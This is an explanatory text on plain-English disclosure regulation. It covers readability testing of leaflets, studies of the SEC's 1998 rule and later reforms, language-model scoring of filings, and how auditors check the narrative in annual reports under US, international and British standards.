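1. The company decides which information matters most, such as serious side effects. It writes 12 to 15 questions in different words from the leaflet, so that people can't answer by matching phrases.
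2. It tries out the questions on three to six people.
3. An interviewer tests the leaflet on new participants, for up to 45 minutes each. They find the relevant information, explain it in their own words and say what they would do. The company leaves out doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and tries to include people who find written information difficult.
4. The company revises the leaflet and tests it on new people until ten of them give satisfactory results. It then tests the final version on ten more.

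The leaflet passes if, for each question, at least 16 of the 20 people answer correctly. This threshold comes from the guideline's target that 90 percent of people find the information and 90 percent of those understand it, or 81 percent overall. The company can't average the results across questions, so 14 easy questions don't make up for one that most people get wrong.

The last 20 interviews take up to 15 hours in total, and the company must also recruit people, write the questions and run the earlier rounds. This takes far more time than applying a formula, but it is modest compared with the 60 extra hours per filing that the SEC expected plain English drafting to take in the first year. Companies can sometimes save money by using results from a similar leaflet. *Readability testing and bridging* sets out the Norwegian Medical Products Agency's version of the requirement.

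Testing a document on 20 people is enough to reveal serious problems but not to measure understanding precisely. If only 65 percent of all patients could answer a question correctly, a random sample of 20 would still reach a pass mark of 16 correct answers about 12 percent of the time.

The choice of questions matters more. If the chemical company based its questions on the empty passage, it might ask what could happen if something went wrong at a plant, and nearly everyone would correctly answer that profits might fall. Nobody could answer a question about what inspectors found last year, because the passage doesn't include that information. The guideline forbids trivial questions, and a medicines regulator can also check the questions against its own file on the drug. A securities regulator usually has no such file on a chemical plant, so it would need to work out the important questions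 from its content rules and public records.

Readers can also understand a document and still judge it poorly. The American Accounting Association (2017) describes an experiment with 203 people recruited online, which suggested that readable disclosures may make investors rely too heavily on the company's account and pay less attention to outside information. A reader test can't correct for that. If a company writes that it has replaced 12 valves when it has replaced only 4, a reader who answers "12" has still understood the text.

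### Scoring and summarising with language models

A language model can do some of this reading cheaply. Unlike McClane's program, it can assess whether a word is concrete in its context, and it can list the sentences it marked down so an official can check them.

The scores still need testing against human readers. Loughran and McDonald repeat other researchers' warnings that many machine-learning methods are black boxes prone to catastrophic errors. In an early version of one study of news articles, the software classed "milk" as a positive word and "banana" as a negative one. Today's language models are much better, but a score of 7 out of 10 means little until someone has shown that people understand documents scored 7 better than those scored 4. A regulator would have to repeat that test when it changed models. Companies could also keep revising their drafts until the model scored them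 well, even if the text became no clearer to people.

A model may be more useful for answering the questions from a reader test. The regulator would tell it to use only the document and to quote the passage that supports each answer. If a capable model can't find last year's inspection results, a human reader probably can't either, and the regulator knows what to ask the company. A correct answer is weaker evidence that people can find the information, because a model can find a sentence on page 90 that most people would never reach.

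Models can also summarise a document for its readers. McClane predicted in 2018 that software would eventually condense disclosures so well that their style would hardly matter, but thought rules on style would remain important until the technology was widely available, as it is now. Boilerplate helps the software, because standard wording makes it easier to compare companies and detect what one has left out. If nine chemical companies report their inspection results and a tenth doesn't, a program can flag the gap.

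But a summary of the empty passage would be just as empty. A model might also drop an important qualification, and the executives who certified the 10-K have not certified the summary. Readers would still need a clear original to check the summary against.

### An order of tests for a regulator

A regulator could combine the tests like this:

1. Before seeing the draft, list the facts that a reader should be able to find. For a chemical company, these would include failed safety inspections and their likely cost.
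2. Run the cheap programs on every document. Copying, stickiness and low specificity help to find empty text, and a composite score helps to find bad style. Use the results to decide what to read, and don't set a pass mark that companies can write to. Fog adds little to a composite score, and file size is mainly useful for spotting sudden growth in one company's reports.
3. Ask a language model to find each fact on the list and quote the passage. Have an official check the quotations and look for anything the model missed.
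4. Have an official read the documents that look worst and ask the companies for specific changes.
5. Test the most important passages on the people they are meant for, using questions that the regulator has written or approved. If readers fail a question, the company rewrites the passage and tries it on new people.

The regulator could save the last step for new kinds of document and for passages where a misunderstanding would do the most harm.

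## Testing whether the plain English rule worked

Researchers have used these measures to ask whether companies wrote differently after 1998 and whether anyone benefited. Both questions are hard to answer because the SEC gave every company the same deadline, 1 October 1998. If it had started with a random half of companies, researchers could have compared the two halves. Instead they mostly compare documents from before and after the rule, so anything else that changed in those years can look like an effect of the rule. Some companies also switched to plain English before the deadline, as early as the start of the pilot programme in 1996, and the others could read the SEC's proposal from January 1997.

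### Changes in style after 1998

Loughran and McDonald (2014), in *Regulation and financial disclosure*, examined prospectuses and 10-Ks from 1994 to 2009 and concluded that the rule had substantively changed how managers wrote. 10-Ks changed too, although the 1998 rule did not directly cover them. Companies became more likely to improve the style of a 10-K before selling shares, and better-governed companies were more likely to follow the plain English principles.

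The SEC had encouraged companies to write everything plainly, so some of them may have improved their 10-Ks voluntarily. Others were probably complying with Rule 421(d), which applied to the risk factors in a 10-K if a prospectus relied on them. A company about to sell shares therefore had a legal reason to make its 10-K clearer. The last few years of the sample also fall under a wider rule. The SEC extended the plain English rules to companies' regular reports in 2005, according to an SEC document quoted in IR Impact's *Are issuers heeding SEC guidelines on clear writing?* (2016).

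McClane's 2,255 prospectuses come from companies that first sold shares to the public between 1996 and 2010. Their plain English scores started climbing steeply in January 1998, peaked in mid-2000 and then drifted down. Copying fell after October 1998 and rose again from 2003. The table below gives the change in each section's average from before October 1998 to after it. The averages account for the company's age and industry, the size of the sale and the banks involved.

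| Section of the prospectus | Change in plain English score | Change in similarity to recent prospectuses in the same industry (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | +2.8 to +2.9 | −0.06 |
| Business description | +2.2 to +2.3 | −0.03 |
| Use of proceeds | +0.8 to +1.2 | −0.05 |
| Management's discussion and analysis | +0.9 | −0.01 |
| Whole prospectus | +1.8 to +1.9 | −0.07 |

The scores have no natural unit, but they rose most in the risk factors, the only one of the four sections that Rule 421(d) covers. One would expect this if the rule caused the change. McClane regards the gains in the other sections as spillover, though the looser Rule 421(b) already required clear writing throughout the prospectus. He calls the changes statistically significant, but the tables he cites report tests of whether each average differs from zero. The useful test is whether the two averages differ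 from each other.

McClane writes in one passage that scores were falling until the rule took effect, and in another that they were stable or rising gently until January 1998. If they were already rising, some of the later improvement might have happened without the rule. McClane also dates the SEC's proposal to early 1998 in one footnote, but correctly to January 1997 in others. The SEC adopted the rule in January 1998, so scores began to climb steeply when companies learned that plain English would be compulsory. If the second description is right, a year's notice and a voluntary pilot had produced at most a gentle rise, which supports the SEC's view that advice alone was not enough. Copying in risk factors, however, began to fall in 1997, before the SEC adopted the rule.

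The improvement in style lasted only in the section on how the company would use the proceeds. In management's discussion and analysis, scores eventually dropped well below their level before the rule. The table still shows a gain there, probably because it includes the peak years. McClane suggests that the SEC and lawyers stopped paying attention, or that the SEC was unwilling or unable to enforce such a subjective rule. The peak also came at the end of the internet boom, when an unusual mix of companies was going public. Adjusting for industry and the size of the sale may not completely remove the effect of that mix.

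### The 2003 guidance on copying

In 2003 the SEC tried to reduce boilerplate in the section of company reports called management's discussion and analysis. Its staff had reviewed reports by the 500 largest US companies and criticised those that repeated figures from the financial statements without analysing them. In December the SEC issued guidance telling companies to make the section specific and to "avoid generic or boilerplate disclosure". The guidance was not a rule, but lawyers usually follow SEC guidance because comments from its staff can delay a sale.

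The guidance allowed McClane to use a difference-in-differences test, which is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison. The test compares the change in a group that a policy targets with the change in a group that it doesn't. Suppose similarity in management's discussion and analysis rose from 0.30 to 0.36 after the guidance, while similarity in the other sections rose from 0.30 to 0.33. The rise in the other sections suggests that copying would have risen by 0.03 anyway, so the estimated effect of the guidance is the remaining 0.03.

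McClane found that copying increased more in the section the SEC had targeted than in the others. He estimated the extra increase in similarity at about 0.02 when he followed the law firms representing the banks that managed the sale, and about 0.04 when he followed the banks themselves. Both increases are modest compared with the section's average similarity of 0.33.

He offers several explanations. Lawyers who knew that the SEC was watching may have preferred wording that its staff and other law firms had already accepted. Companies may also have had strategic reasons to be vague in a section that officials would read closely. They may have ignored the guidance, though that would not explain why copying rose faster in that section than elsewhere. Cautious companies may also have borrowed wording to meet the many new disclosure requirements of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress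 passed after several corporate scandals.

The results give good reason to doubt that the guidance reduced copying, but only weak evidence that it increased copying. The test assumes that, without the guidance, copying would have changed in the same way in every section, but McClane acknowledges that the business description followed a different trend. Copying there did not rise after 2003, so including it in the comparison group could exaggerate the estimate. Sarbanes-Oxley might also explain the result. McClane argues that it can't because the new regulations did not mention boilerplate, but copying could still increase if hundreds of companies met a new requirement with the same paragraph. He also found no effect when he followed the companies' own lawyers, who usually do most of the drafting.

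### The growth of the annual report

Dyer and colleagues found less encouraging results for 10-Ks. They studied 75,991 reports by 10,452 companies from 1996 to 2013. As the reports doubled in length, they became more repetitive, less specific and harder to read, and companies reused more of their own and each other's wording. By 2013 the median report repeated about 3,300 words verbatim, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Ever-Expanding 10-K*, the researchers' summary of an earlier version of the study.

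Later studies find that readability has continued to decline. *Lost in the fog* covers nearly 200,000 10-Ks over 26 years. By its Fog scores, readers have needed nearly a month more schooling each year to understand management's discussion and analysis, or about two years more in total. In *Decoding the complexity*, Humphery-Jenner (2025) reports that file size, the Fog index and the Bog index have all worsened for US-listed companies, with spikes around economic downturns and major regulatory changes. Britain has the problem too. HSBC's 2007 annual report was so heavy that the Royal Mail limited how many copies its postal workers could carry.

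New requirements explain the growth in length better than a failure of the plain English rule does. Three topics were behind the growth: fair value (estimates of what assets are worth today, and write-downs when they lose value), internal controls and risk factors. Dyer and colleagues found that text on each topic increased sharply in the year its new requirement took effect. The growth remained when they followed the same companies over time and accounted for their size, complexity and exposure to lawsuits. The plain English rule was unlikely to prevent this growth because the SEC had decided not to limit length.

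New requirements can also make a report's average style worse even if nobody writes worse than before. Suppose a report has 23,000 words, with 55 names, dates and numbers per 1,000 words. The company then adds 27,000 words on new topics, with 45 per 1,000. The average falls to about 50, although the original text is unchanged. Dyer and colleagues found that text on the three growing topics was less specific, more repetitive and more generic than the rest, and that its growth contributed significantly to the overall decline.

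That doesn't entirely excuse the rule's disappointing results. Companies can write plainly about a required topic, but those less affected by a new requirement often produced especially generic and complex text. Fair value was a partial exception, where companies seem to have been more willing to leave out what was immaterial to them. The risk factors are the clearest disappointment, because companies have had to write them in plain English in their 10-Ks since 2005.

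The study cannot show how these reports would have looked without the rule. It has little data from before 1998, and the rule did not directly cover these reports for most of its first decade. Dyer and colleagues also warn that their measures do not show whether the added text was useful. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's summary, they report that text on risk factors seemed to give investors new information, because it was associated with more trading and with share price movements around the filing date. They found no such evidence for text on internal controls or fair value. Risk factors may therefore inform investors even when lawyers write them for other lawyers.

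### Effects on investors and costs

Researchers can't easily observe whether investors understood a prospectus, so they look at prices. When a company first sells shares to the public, the price usually jumps on the first day of trading. If shares sold at $20 close at $25, the price has risen 25 percent, and the company could have raised more money. Financial economists call this underpricing. Banks aim for a discount of about 15 percent, but investors may demand a larger one if they know little about the company.

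McClane found that more copying was associated with more underpricing. When a company's risk factors were 0.1 more similar to those in other recent prospectuses, its first-day share price jump was 2 to 3 percentage points larger. The difference was 4 to 5 points for management's discussion and analysis, and 5 to 6 for the use of proceeds. The plain English score showed no significant link to underpricing in any section of the prospectus. Investors may care less about short sentences and active verbs than about specific content, or the score may be too noisy to reveal a small effect.

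Copying may not have caused the underpricing. A young, risky company might hire less careful lawyers and also have to sell its shares cheaply. McClane adjusts for the company's age and the size of the sale, and finds similar results for risk factors among deals run by the busiest banks, which screen their clients. These checks make the alternative explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

Copying could contribute to underpricing even if investors don't read the prospectus closely. McClane points out that lawyers have to gather facts to replace a generic warning. Once the chemical company's lawyers knew about the 19 remaining valves at Milford, the company could mention them in its presentations to the large investors who set the price.

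McClane calculates that a 0.1 increase in copying in the risk factors costs a company $5.1 million to $6.1 million in underpricing. His own results imply less than half that. The average deal raised $93.2 million, so an extra jump of 2.4 to 2.7 percent comes to $2.2 million to $2.5 million.

The savings from copying are much smaller than the corrected loss. For each additional 0.1 of similarity across the whole prospectus, legal fees fall by $39,600 to $52,000 according to the article's text, or by about $52,000 to $67,000 according to its table. It would be odd for so many companies to give up $2 million to save $67,000, unless they don't notice the loss or rewriting the prospectus wouldn't recover it.

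Companies that copied more of their risk factors were also more likely to be sued. A 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with a 2 to 3 percentage point higher chance of an investor class action within a year, compared with an average chance of 4 percent. But companies that copied more of their business description were less likely to be sued, so copying does not seem to increase the risk of lawsuits in every section.

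The SEC had worried about the cost of drafting, and critics had feared delays. McClane found no evidence of either problem. Prospectuses with better plain English scores had slightly lower legal fees, though this link was weak for most sections. These prospectuses also took about as long as others to get from first filing to sale. The figures leave out the time the company's staff spent on the document and any extra weeks of drafting before the first filing.

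*The Plain English Mandate and Ex Ante Uncertainty* (Thai, Clarkson and Herbohn, 2025) found a benefit from style as well as specificity. The study scored 1,377 prospectuses from 2002 to 2019 on conciseness, specificity, uncertain wording, repetition and bullet points. Companies that followed the SEC's guidelines more closely had steadier share prices in the 60 days after going public. The benefit stopped at about the 87th percentile of compliance, so most companies could have written more plainly before reaching that limit.

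Every prospectus in that sample postdates the rule, so the study compares careful drafters with careless ones and can't show the rule's effect. Bullet points, which the SEC recommends, were associated with more volatile prices. Thai and colleagues found that bullet points, uncertain words and specific details all partly reflected how risky a company already was. A company with more risks has more to list, so the bullets themselves may not have caused the volatility.

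The SEC most wanted to help ordinary investors. Loughran (2010), in *Measuring Readability in Financial Text*, reported that companies with plainer 10-Ks had more trading by small investors, but this too is an association. Experiments can provide better evidence of cause because the researcher decides who reads which version. Thai and colleagues cite one in which investors, especially the least sophisticated, overreacted to disclosures that followed the SEC's guidelines more closely. *The Inconsistent Effects of Plain English Disclosures on Nonprofessional Investors’ Risk Judgments* (2018) found no uniform effect on how such investors judge risk. More trading by small investors therefore doesn't prove that they make better decisions.

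The benefit to lenders may be clearer. *The semantic complexity of financial disclosures* (Anand, Basu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Bonsall and Miller found, using a difference-in-differences test, that the 1998 rule made affected companies' filings more readable and reduced those companies' borrowing costs. This is better evidence of cause than the correlation between unclear reports and high interest rates, though it still depends on a suitable comparison group.

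### Semantic complexity and the Plain Writing Act

An earlier paper by three of the same researchers had produced a result in the rule's favour. *A new proxy of financial texts' readability* (Anand, Basu and Pathak, 2021) introduced a "semantic complexity index", the gap between two software estimates of a text's tone. One estimate counted positive and negative words, and the other also considered phrases and modifiers such as "barely" and "however". The index for the median company's management's discussion and analysis rose until about 1999 and then declined, and the researchers attributed the decline to the plain English rule.

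Over the same period, 1995 to 2018, the typical sentence in that section grew from about 25 words to about 30, and the section grew from about 3,000 words to more than 8,000. The SEC's principles include using short sentences but cover no modifiers except multiple negatives, so drafters did worse on sentence length, the measure closest to the rule.

The result also depends on how the researchers define complexity. In 2024 Anand and colleagues redefined the index as the share of sentences containing at least one modifier. Under that definition, the average rose from 22 percent in 1994–2002 to about 25 percent in 2003–2011, then fell to 24 percent. A company could also lower its score by deleting useful qualifications, for example by changing "We repaired the valves, but not the pipes" to "We repaired the valves".

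The 2024 study also tested the effects of the 1998 rule and the Plain Writing Act of 2010. For each, Anand and colleagues compared companies in the most complex 5 percent with similar companies in the least complex 5 percent. They expected a successful measure to steady the complex companies' share prices after 10-K filings. They found no significant effect for the 1998 rule, but a significant one for the Act.

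They suggest that the 1998 rule had no effect because it was only advisory, but it was compulsory for prospectuses. For 10-Ks it was mostly advisory until 2005, and their test used data only up to 2004. The test therefore provides little evidence of what the rule achieved where it was compulsory.

Their result for the Plain Writing Act should be treated with even more caution, because the Act applies to federal agencies, not companies. The SEC's *Plain Writing Initiative* explains that the Act requires agencies, including the SEC, to write their own new and substantially revised documents in plain language from October 2011. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the Act was not directly relevant to companies' disclosure policies, but conclude that companies with the most complex reports simplified them because of it. Their test measured share prices, which can become steadier for reasons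 unrelated to writing.

To check for a coincidence, they tested 2007 and 2015 as false dates for the Act and found no similar effect in either year. So something may well have changed for these companies after 2010. To credit the Act, a researcher would have to show how a duty on agencies reached companies. For example, SEC staff might have started asking for plainer filings in their comment letters. Other rules and market conditions also changed after the financial crisis. Anand and colleagues cite other studies that credit the Act with plainer company filings, but the same question applies to those studies.

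### The 2020 reforms

The SEC's 2020 reforms required companies to summarize risk sections longer than 15 pages. The reforms also let companies write less by updating their business description instead of repeating it in full, and by linking to information on lawsuits that appeared elsewhere in the report.

*A Content Analysis of the Modernization of Regulation S-K* (Swift and Colon, 2024) examined 75 of the S&P 100 companies for two years before and two years after the changes. The business and risk sections became longer. Fog scores didn't change significantly, and companies copied as much of their legal sections from year to year as before. Large companies evidently made little use of their new freedom to leave things out. By reading the reports themselves, Swift and Colon found that many companies had trimmed their risk factors to just under 15 pages, which exempted them from writing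 the summary. A page threshold can therefore shorten some documents even while the average length grows.

Swift and Colon conclude that the SEC missed its goals. But their study has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of the reforms from those of the pandemic, which gave companies new risks to describe in the same years. Reports might have grown even more without the reforms. The sample also leaves out smaller companies, for which the researchers expect a lighter reporting burden to matter more.

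## How an auditor reads the narrative beside audited accounts

A company can follow every plain-English principle and still publish something false. The auditor may notice, because auditors have to read the rest of the annual report as well as the accounts. Auditing standards differ in what the auditor must compare the text with and what the auditor must then tell the public.

Suppose the chemical company with the corroded valves at Milford is about to publish its annual report. Its revenue rose 3.2 percent, from $500 million to $516 million. In the letter at the front, the chief executive claims that revenue grew 12 percent and that the company runs "the safest plants in the industry". The accounts contradict the growth figure and contain nothing about safety.

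### The auditor's steps in the United States

The PCAOB's *AS 2710* applies to annual reports, including the Form 10-K, and to any other document that the client asks the auditor to look at. The auditor works through these steps:

1. Read the other information and consider whether it is materially inconsistent with the financial statements.
2. If it is, work out whether the accounts or the audit report need changing. The letter could be right and the accounts wrong.
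3. If the accounts and the audit report are sound, ask the company to revise the text.
4. If the company doesn't fix it, tell the audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit.
5. Consider going further, by adding a paragraph about the inconsistency to the audit report, withholding the report from the document, or resigning.

The choice at the last step depends on the circumstances and on how serious the inconsistency is.

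The auditor can see from the income statement alone that the 12 percent claim fails at the first step. The chief executive may have been thinking of one division. If so, the company can fix the letter by naming the division and giving the overall figure beside it.

The auditor must also consider how the company presents its information. Suppose the letter gives the correct revenue figures but plots them on a chart whose axis starts at $490 million. This year's bar would be 2.6 times as tall as last year's, and the auditor could reasonably object.

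The auditor's check on the safety claim is different and weaker, because the accounts contain nothing to compare it with. If the auditor comes to believe that such a statement is materially false, the auditor must discuss it with the company. The PCAOB cautions that the auditor may lack the expertise to judge the statement, that there may be no standards for judging it, and that the company may have a legitimate difference of opinion. All three cautions apply here. "Safest" could mean the fewest injuries per hour worked, the fewest leaks or the fewest failed inspections, over whatever period suits the company.

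An auditor who still has good grounds for concern suggests that the company consult someone else, such as its lawyers. If the auditor concludes after the discussion that the statement is false, they write to the company and its audit committee and consider taking legal advice on what to do next. The standard leaves the choice of next steps to the auditor's judgement, but those it lists for this kind of error don't include adding a paragraph to the audit report.

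All of this depends on the auditor already having a reason to doubt the claim. The auditor has no duty to corroborate it, and so need not ask for injury records, visit Milford or look up what the state inspectors found. Unless the inspectors' letter is among the audit papers, the auditor can read the claim and do nothing more about it. An investor can't tell whether the auditor saw the letter, because the standard does not require the auditor to publish anything after reading the claim and finding no problem.

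A company can also hire the auditor to give an opinion on information outside the audited accounts. AS 2710 does not apply to that information, and a footnote in the standard says that "mere reading" is an inadequate basis for an opinion. The auditor would have to gather evidence, as in the assurance of a sustainability report.

### What the international standard adds

The IAASB published a draft of a stronger international standard in November 2012 and a second draft in 2014. The IAASB (2014) explained that readers had come to rely more on the prose in annual reports and needed a clearer account of what the auditor had done with it. The final version, *International Standard on Auditing 720 (Revised)*, applies to financial periods ending on or after 15 December 2016.

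The international auditing standard, ISA 720 (Revised), has two main requirements that the US standard, AS 2710, does not. The auditor must compare the narrative with what they learned during the audit, as well as with the accounts. They must also report the result in a section of the audit report, normally headed "Other Information".

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) bases the British standard on the international text, and its edition explains how auditors do the work. They don't have to check every figure, only a selection that matter most to readers or are sensitive, such as senior managers' pay. Junior staff can compare figures with the accounts, but someone more experienced should compare the prose with what the team knows. That person may often rely on memory rather than return to the audit papers. This saves time, but a partner who has forgotten a letter from inspectors will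 not notice that it contradicts a safety claim in the report.

If the auditor did read the letter, perhaps when deciding whether the company should record a liability for fines, and remembers it, then the safety claim conflicts with what the auditor knows. It therefore goes through the same process as the growth figure. The auditor discusses the claim with managers and may ask them to support it. If they produce injury statistics that show the company ahead of its competitors, the auditor might accept the claim as a fair difference of judgement. Otherwise the auditor asks managers to correct it and, if they refuse, asks the board. If the board also refuses, the auditor describes the misstatement in the audit report or, where the law allows, resigns.

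An auditor who never saw the letter still has to stay alert while reading. The risk section of the same annual report might mention 31 corroded valves, which would be hard to reconcile with the chief executive's letter. The auditor might also have read about the inspection in a newspaper. The auditor has to pursue anything that looks wrong, but may not know enough about valve corrosion to judge the company's answer. In that case, the auditor can ask the company to consult a qualified expert. If that does not settle the matter, the auditor can take legal advice, consider mentioning the problem in the audit report, or resign.

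The auditor does not have to collect more evidence than the audit of the accounts requires. The safety claim can therefore go unchallenged under the international standard too, if nothing in the audit or the report casts doubt on it.

### Text that omits or obscures

The international standard defines a misstatement broadly, to include both text that is wrong and text that misleads because it "omits or obscures information necessary for a proper understanding" of a matter the company has chosen to discuss. For example, if a company claims to list the performance measures its managers use, leaving one out could make the list misleading.

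This definition covers some boilerplate. The company's warning that its plants "may from time to time fall short of applicable safety standards" is true. But it raises the subject of failed inspections, which a reader can't properly understand without knowing about last year's failure at Milford. An auditor who knows about that failure therefore has grounds to object, which a rule on style would not provide.

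However, the definition covers only matters that the company discloses, so a company that writes nothing about safety has not omitted anything under that definition. An adviser who wanted to avoid trouble with the auditor might recommend deleting the warning instead of adding the facts. To close this gap, someone has to specify what the report must contain.

### What was new in Britain in 2026

Britain partly does this by requiring the auditor to consider the legal requirements for the narrative. The FRC revised its standard, *ISA (UK) 720*, in May 2026 and published the text on 24 June, according to its page for the standard. The revised standard applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. If a company's year starts in January, the change will first affect its annual report for 2027, unless the auditor adopts the standard early.

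Under the revised text, the narrative is also misstated if it does not comply with the laws and regulations that apply to it. Auditors must look for legally required information that the company has left out. They must carry out whatever procedures they judge necessary to identify such legal problems and any inconsistencies with the accounts or their own knowledge.

Most of this predates 2026. The FRC introduced the legal check in 2016, as it explained at a webinar recorded in its *Improving transparency* (2025). The Companies Act already required many British auditors to report whether certain parts of the annual report, such as the directors' report, met the legal requirements.

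The FRC's legal check now covers any part of the annual report that has legal requirements attached. It used to cover only "statutory other information", meaning documents on which the law requires auditors to report publicly. Ireland keeps that narrower scope in *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 720* (2026), revised by its audit regulator, IAASA. The Irish standard also requires auditors to carry out the necessary procedures when a company has to prepare statutory other information, so that duty was probably not new in Britain either. British auditors must now also understand, as far as necessary, how the company prepares its other information. For the chief executive's letter, that could mean asking who supplied the 12 percent figure and who checked it.

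The FRC's draft had seemed to go further because it left out wording that limited the legal check to work done "in the course of the audit". At the webinar the FRC called those words redundant, because the whole standard applies only within an audit, but this did not reassure auditors. The FRC's *Enhanced Auditor Reporting* (2026) summarises the 27 responses to the consultation, 14 of which came from audit firms. Seventeen respondents agreed in principle with dropping the special category. Many, including some supporters, feared that auditors would have to learn every law that might apply to an annual report and assess sustainability claims outside their expertise. They also expected higher costs for auditors and companies.

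The FRC replied that it had never meant to widen the duty, and put the limit back. It added that auditors need to know only the generally accepted requirements, and only to the extent necessary. It expects this to create no extra work. Investor groups had generally accepted higher costs across the package of reforms, provided they got useful information in return. That was an argument for a stronger duty, but the FRC chose to clarify this standard rather than make it more demanding.

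The legal check can still help an auditor notice omissions. British law requires some companies to describe matters such as their "principal risks". If the chemical company reported in Britain and deleted every mention of safety, an auditor who knew that its largest plant might close could ask whether the required description of risks was complete. But the Financial Reporting Council does not expect auditors to assess whether the directors have dealt with every risk, and an auditor who had never heard about the inspection would have no reason to ask.

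| Claim in the letter | United States (AS 2710) | International standard | Britain (revised 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue grew 12 percent; the accounts show 3.2 percent | Ask for a correction, then tell the audit committee and consider adding a paragraph to the audit report, withholding it or resigning | Ask managers and then the board for a correction; if they refuse, describe the misstatement in the audit report or resign | Same as the international standard |
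| Safest plants; the auditor knows about the failed inspection | Discuss it and suggest outside advice; if the claim still seems false, write to the company and its audit committee | Treat it as a conflict with knowledge from the audit and follow the same steps as for revenue | Same, and consider whether the company has left out anything the law requires |
| Safest plants; the auditor knows nothing about inspections | Read the claim, with no duty to look further | Stay alert for contradictions in the report or with general knowledge | Same as the international standard |

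### Documents the auditor does not have to read

AS 2710 excludes prospectuses, as the international and British standards do, so the duty to read does not apply to the documents that the plain English rule was written for. In the United States, the PCAOB instead refers auditors to AS 4101, which covers their responsibilities for filings under federal securities laws, and AS 6101, which covers the letters they write for underwriters (the banks managing the sale) and certain others who request them.

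The exclusion matters less when a prospectus relies on the risk factors in the company's 10-K, because an auditor has already had to read those as part of the annual report. A company selling shares to the public for the first time has no earlier 10-K to refer to, and its investors know the least about it.

Companies can also move a claim outside the material auditors must read. The PCAOB's *AI 20*, an official interpretation of the standard, treats a website as a way of distributing information rather than as a document, so auditors don't have to read what surrounds the accounts there. The British standard doesn't require auditors to search a company's website either. It also generally excludes separate sustainability reports, unless the company distributes them to shareholders with the annual report or incorporates them by cross-reference.

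The chemical company could therefore delete "the safest plants in the industry" from its letter at the auditor's request and leave the same words on its website. It could also announce 12 percent growth in a preliminary results statement before the annual report comes out, since the international and British standards also exclude preliminary statements. Only people who read the annual report would see the auditor's correction.

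### Almost nine thousand audit reports and no misstatements

Researchers can count what auditors report in the published "Other Information" section. *Understanding and evaluating the effectiveness of ASA 720* (Fu and Simnett, 2024) examined 8,965 audit reports on 2,405 Australian listed companies from 2017 to 2022. ASA 720, the Australian standard, closely follows the international one.

| Auditor's conclusion on the other information | Number of reports |
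|---|---|
| Nothing to report | 8,937 |
| A material misstatement that the company had not corrected | 0 |
| Unable to conclude | 3 |
| No conclusion given | 25 |

Of the 8,940 reports that gave a conclusion, Fu and Simnett's summary describes three as modified conclusions. In all three cases, the auditors couldn't get enough evidence about the accounts, so they couldn't tell whether the narrative was right either. Over the six years, no auditor in the sample publicly identified an uncorrected misstatement in the narrative.

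One explanation is that auditors find errors and companies quietly correct them before publication. The standard encourages this, because the auditor must ask for a correction first and goes public only if the company refuses. If auditors had objected to something in just one report in a hundred, there would have been about 90 disputes, and companies would have had to give way in all of them. They might well have done so, because they had little to gain by refusing and could avoid a public rebuke by changing a sentence.

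The same zero would appear if auditors barely read the prose. The best evidence for that comes from Britain, where the FRC's *Auditors must improve their work on the ‘front end’ of company reports* (2018) found that auditors' work on other information did not consistently meet the standards. Practice varied between audit teams at the same firm. The FRC partly blamed the standards for not prescribing enough, and firms' own guidance was also too loose. The review covered 30 audits by six firms, according to BloombergQuint's *Regulator Tells U.K. Auditors to Do Better on Company Reports*.

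The FRC's review was small, covered another country soon after the standard changed, and also found examples of good practice. Still, it is direct evidence about the work itself, unlike the Australian count. Auditors also left the required conclusion out of 25 Australian reports, which suggests some carelessness, although 14 of those cases came in the first year of the new rules.

Both explanations are probably right, but for different kinds of text. An auditor can check a growth rate against the accounts in a minute, and the company cannot defend a wrong figure. To challenge "the safest plants in the industry", an auditor has to know something about the plants and then argue with managers over what "safest" means. Auditors therefore probably get wrong numbers corrected quietly and scrutinise claims like this one much less.

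A regulator with access to audit files could test this by comparing the first draft the auditor received with the published report and counting the changes the auditor asked for. British auditors must keep a record of their procedures and the final version of the text. The Financial Reporting Council could make the comparison easier by requiring them to keep the first draft too.

### Whether the auditor had the text in time

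Quiet correction also requires the auditor to see the text before the company publishes it. In Australia, 85.0 percent of audit reports indicated that the auditor had received all the other information before signing, 14.3 percent that the auditor had received part of it, and 0.7 percent that the auditor had received none. When an auditor who had not received everything wrote "nothing to report", the statement applied only to the information received.

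Auditors still have duties towards text that arrives after the audit report is finished, and can ask the company to correct it. If the company refuses, they have to find a way to warn readers outside that report.

Late delivery was most common at the largest companies, where shareholders have the most money at stake. Auditors indicated that everything had arrived in only 72.0 percent of reports on the 100 largest companies and 68.3 percent for the next 100, compared with 92.5 percent for the smallest group. Fu and Simnett suggest this is because large companies announce their results early and publish more documents. Australian listed companies must submit preliminary results within two months of the end of their financial year, and most want the auditor's clearance first, so the auditor may sign before the annual report is finished.

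The overall share of companies that delivered on time to their auditors rose from 79.0 percent in 2017 to 88.4 percent in 2022. Fu and Simnett think auditors gained leverage because they now had to disclose what they hadn't received. Little of the improvement came from the sample including more small companies, which deliver on time more often. With the 2017 mix of company sizes, the 2022 figure would still have been about 87 percent. The disclosure rule may well have helped, but there is no comparison group, and the figure fell from 71 to 66 percent among the second 100 companies.

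Under Britain's firmer rule, an auditor may not sign the audit report until the directors have approved all the other information. The auditor can therefore ask for changes while the company still needs a signature.

### What readers think the auditor checked

The expectation gap is the difference between what readers think a reviewer checked and what the reviewer did check. The FRC said in 2018 that investors often don't realise the audit opinion excludes the other information, as BloombergQuint reported. This text is usually longer than the financial statements, so the misunderstanding is large.

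The "Other Information" section is supposed to correct the impression that the auditor has checked the narrative. In it, the auditor must state that managers are responsible for the narrative, that the audit opinion does not cover it and that the auditor gives no assurance on it. But the auditor usually ends the section by stating that they have nothing to report. Someone who has just read a safety claim in the chief executive's letter could easily take this to mean that the auditor checked the claim and found it true.

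Only 21.7 percent of the Australian reports named the documents the auditor read in the section on other information. The rest repeated the general definition of the term. Fu and Simnett recommend naming the documents to make the section clearer. They also want research into how readers interpret its wording, including the statement that the auditor had not received some documents before signing.

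Managers can add to readers' misunderstanding of what auditors have checked. A company might write that its external auditors "have reviewed the company's internal control" when they only considered it in planning the audit. The PCAOB gives this as an example of an inappropriate statement, and tells auditors to object if managers exaggerate the auditors' role.

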